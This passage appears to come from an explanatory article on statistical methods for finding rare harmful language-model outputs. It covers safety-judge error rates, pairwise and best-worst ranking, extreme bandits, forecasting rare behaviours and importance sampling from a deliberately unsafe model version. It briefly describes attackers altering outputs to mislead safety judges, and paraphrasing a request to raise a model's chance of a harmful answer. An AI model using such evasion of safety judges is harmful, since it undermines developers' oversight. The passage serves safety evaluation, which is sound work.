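Real screens can be much worse at excluding harmless outputs. The MLCommons evaluator missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would catch about 84 of the 100 failures but also flag nearly 38,000 harmless outputs, so only about one in 450 flagged outputs would be a failure. The benchmark's developers tuned the evaluator to miss few hazardous responses, which tends to increase false alarms. They also tested it on responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), which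 are harder to judge than ordinary responses.

A screen that is accurate on a standard test set may be less accurate on new outputs. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) therefore tests how often safety judges pass unsafe outputs when the writing style changes, and when an attacker alters the outputs to mislead the judge.

A developer can check for missed failures by having people read a random sample of the outputs that the screen rejected. In the example, 20 failures are hidden among about 98,900 rejected outputs, so a sample of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of containing at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of nearly 14,000. A second screen may find the failures with less reading, but only if it doesn't miss the same kinds of failures as the first.

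### Sorting outputs into groups

Once a pool contains several failures, the developer needs to separate them from the rest. A full ranking would do this but would waste comparisons on the order of the harmless outputs. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, instead divide a pool into groups whose sizes the user chooses, such as the top 10, the middle 85 and the bottom 5. The algorithm repeats these steps:

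1. Compare each unsettled output with a random rival from the whole pool. The share of comparisons it has won estimates its Borda score.
2. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. The interval narrows as the output takes part in more comparisons.
3. Settle an output once its group is clear. For example, an output leaves the contest for the bottom five when its score is clearly above the fifth-lowest, and it joins the bottom five when its score is clearly below the sixth-lowest.

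The algorithm stops when it has settled every output. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is proportional to

Σ 1/gap²

Each output's gap is the distance from its Borda score to the nearest score on the other side of a group boundary. An output with half the gap needs four times as many comparisons to place in the right group. Heckel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed with far fewer comparisons if no win probability is close to 0 or 1.

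How many comparisons adaptive choice saves depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose 100 outputs have evenly spaced scores and the developer wants the worst five. Only the few outputs near the boundary have small gaps, so the sum of the inverse squared gaps is about 3.1/g², where g is the spacing between neighbouring scores. A design that compares every output equally often has to measure all 100 as precisely as the closest pair requires, which takes about 100/g². The adaptive design needs about 3% as many comparisons, before logarithmic factors. But if five equally bad outputs stand well apart from 95 equally harmless ones, every gap is the same size and adaptive choice saves almost nothing.

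The guarantee also requires many comparisons. Suppose the five bad outputs have Borda scores of 0.10, the others have scores of 0.52, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of error. With the confidence intervals in the proof, the algorithm would need more than 120,000 comparisons. Heckel and colleagues note that these intervals are very conservative. With the narrower intervals from their simulations, the algorithm would still need more than 5,000 comparisons, which is more than the 4,950 in a full round-robin.

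A developer who only wants a shortlist can use far fewer comparisons. If each output is compared with ten others chosen at random, which takes 500 comparisons in total, each bad output has a 93% chance of winning at most two of its ten. About four harmless outputs will also do that badly. An expert can then read the eight or nine shortlisted outputs. This calculation assumes that judges' errors are independent, so the shortlist would probably miss a failure that most judges overlook.

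### What Bradley-Terry adds

Heckel and colleagues' algorithm doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that making this assumption can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, unless some win probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.

Relying on the Bradley-Terry model can also cause errors. Heckel and colleagues simulated searches for the best of ten items, replacing some of the model's win probabilities with random numbers. Their own algorithm kept working, but two algorithms that rely on the model's structure failed much more often as the share of random probabilities grew.

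The exception for near-certain results could matter when looking for failures, because judges may almost always recognise a dangerous output next to a harmless one. If every comparison were certain, a sorting method would need on the order of n log n comparisons to find the top item, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm would need on the order of n² log n. Their algorithm chooses rivals at random, so it makes many comparisons whose results the ranking already implies.

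### Naming the best and the worst of four

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question. A judge sees four items and picks the two extremes, such as the most and the least offensive. If A is the most offensive of four comments and D the least, then A is more offensive than B, C and D, and B and C are more offensive than D. The judge's two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

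In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) tested the method on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowdworkers either rated how positive each term was on a nine-point scale or picked the most positive and most negative of four terms. With all the data, the split-half correlation between rankings was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers.

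The difference was largest for phrases that are awkward to rate. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When people rated the same term twice, they gave a different number 37% of the time.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted judging a set of four as one answer, the same as giving one rating. This is reasonable for single words, but with long outputs a judge would read four times as much for each answer, and the advantage could disappear.

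In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used best-worst scaling to rank 6,000 Reddit comments by offensiveness. They made 12,000 random sets of four comments, with each comment in eight sets. Six crowdworkers picked the most and least offensive comment in each set, which gave 48 judgments per comment. A comment's score is the share of those judgments in which crowdworkers picked it as most offensive minus the share in which they picked it as least offensive. A comment picked as most offensive 30 times and least offensive 3 times would score 27/48, or 0.56.

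The split-half correlation of the scores was 0.88, although the sets covered at most 0.4% of the 18 million possible pairs. Comparing comments should also reduce the effect of long exposure to harmful material on reviewers' judgments. After reading several extremely offensive comments, reviewers can find a moderately offensive one acceptable on its own, but they can still tell which of two is worse.

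Hada and colleagues couldn't tell from the scores alone where offensive comments began, so they had to read comments from different parts of the scale. Comments with scores around zero were mostly neutral, while those above 0.2 were mostly offensive.

The researchers also used word lists to get more offensive comments into the pool people judged. They took a third of the pool from comments with the most negative words and another third from those with the most emotionally intense words. They chose the final third at random, so insults in ordinary words could also be included. Without any such screen, best-worst scaling would be a poor way to look for rare failures. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is a failure, 99.6% of random sets of four contain no failures, so judges would spend nearly all their time ranking harmless outputs.

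### The source with the worst tail

A developer may also have to choose which models or types of prompt to search. The source with the worst average doesn't always produce the worst output. Suppose one model always gives slightly rude answers with a harm score of 1, while another is harmless except for one answer in 1,000 with a score of 500. The first has twice the average harm, but only the second produces anything dangerous.

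Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, study this problem. In each round, an algorithm takes one sample from one source and sees its value. The aim is to make the single largest value as high as possible, and the total doesn't matter. The algorithm should therefore favour the source with the heaviest tail, meaning the one whose very large values become rarer most slowly. Carpentier and Valko assume that the chance of a value above x is approximately

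C · x^(−α)

when x is large. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, first samples every source a fixed number of times and estimates α and C for each. It then calculates an optimistic estimate of the largest value that each source would produce over the whole budget, samples the source with the highest estimate, and updates the figures.

In one simulation, the first of three sources had α = 1.5. The second returned zero 80% of the time but otherwise had α = 1.1. The first source had the higher average, 3.0 against 2.2, and its typical maximum after 100 samples was also larger, about 27 against 21. But after 10,000 samples, the typical maximum was about 590 for the first source and 1,400 for the second. Someone running a small test can therefore pick the wrong source, even by comparing only the worst output from each.

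A standard bandit algorithm that seeks the highest average eventually settled on the first source and did worse than ExtremeHunter. ExtremeHunter also did best at finding the largest bursts of activity in real network traffic from five laptops. When the source with the heaviest tail also had the highest average, the standard algorithm found it sooner than ExtremeHunter did.

These methods require a number for each output, which comparisons don't provide. People also tend to score harm on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, which has no tail. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) points out that when values have an upper limit, any method that keeps sampling every source will eventually get close to that limit. On such a scale, asking which source most often produces a 5 is more useful.

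### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A model may answer a dangerous request safely 999 times and harmfully once, so a single answer reveals little about the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. It then uses a small set of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

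The method assumes that the highest probabilities of a harmful answer follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose the highest probability is typically 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) among 1,000 queries. Ten times as many queries multiplied the exponent by 3/4. If this continues, the exponent is −2.25 for 10,000 queries and −1.69 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time. The method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the small set.

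Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Claude models with machine-written queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they didn't use a judge. The forecasts assume that future users will ask the same kinds of question, but real attackers change their approach when one fails.

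The forecasts can also help a developer decide which source to search. Jones and colleagues had a fixed budget for generating attacks, which they could spend on either an expensive model or a cheap one that could write 10 to 100 times as many. Using the forecasts, they picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

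### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 directly takes tens of thousands of answers to the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create it by changing the model's internal activations, then correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by

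(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe model)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. Each occurrence then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer appears about 100 times, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001. In 500 samples from the original model, the answer would have a 95% chance of never appearing. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models.

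Angell and colleagues also measured how much a tester can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and had a language model judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
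| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 look similar after one answer per request but very different after 10,000. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobia raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A developer looking for failures should therefore repeat each request and also vary its wording.

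The rarer an event is, the harder it is to estimate its probability. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small models. They break a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance of following the last give a total probability of 1 in a million. Some older methods often find no examples and estimate zero, which could falsely reassure a developer. Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. An estimator that tends to guess too high did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, but it would also cause more false alarms.

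The automatic judge's errors become important at this scale. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers at random, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer among 10,000, even if the model never produced anything harmful. The higher figures in Angell and colleagues' table therefore depend on the judge making very few false alarms. People could read a sample of the flagged answers to estimate how many are harmful, then compare the harmful ones to find the most serious.
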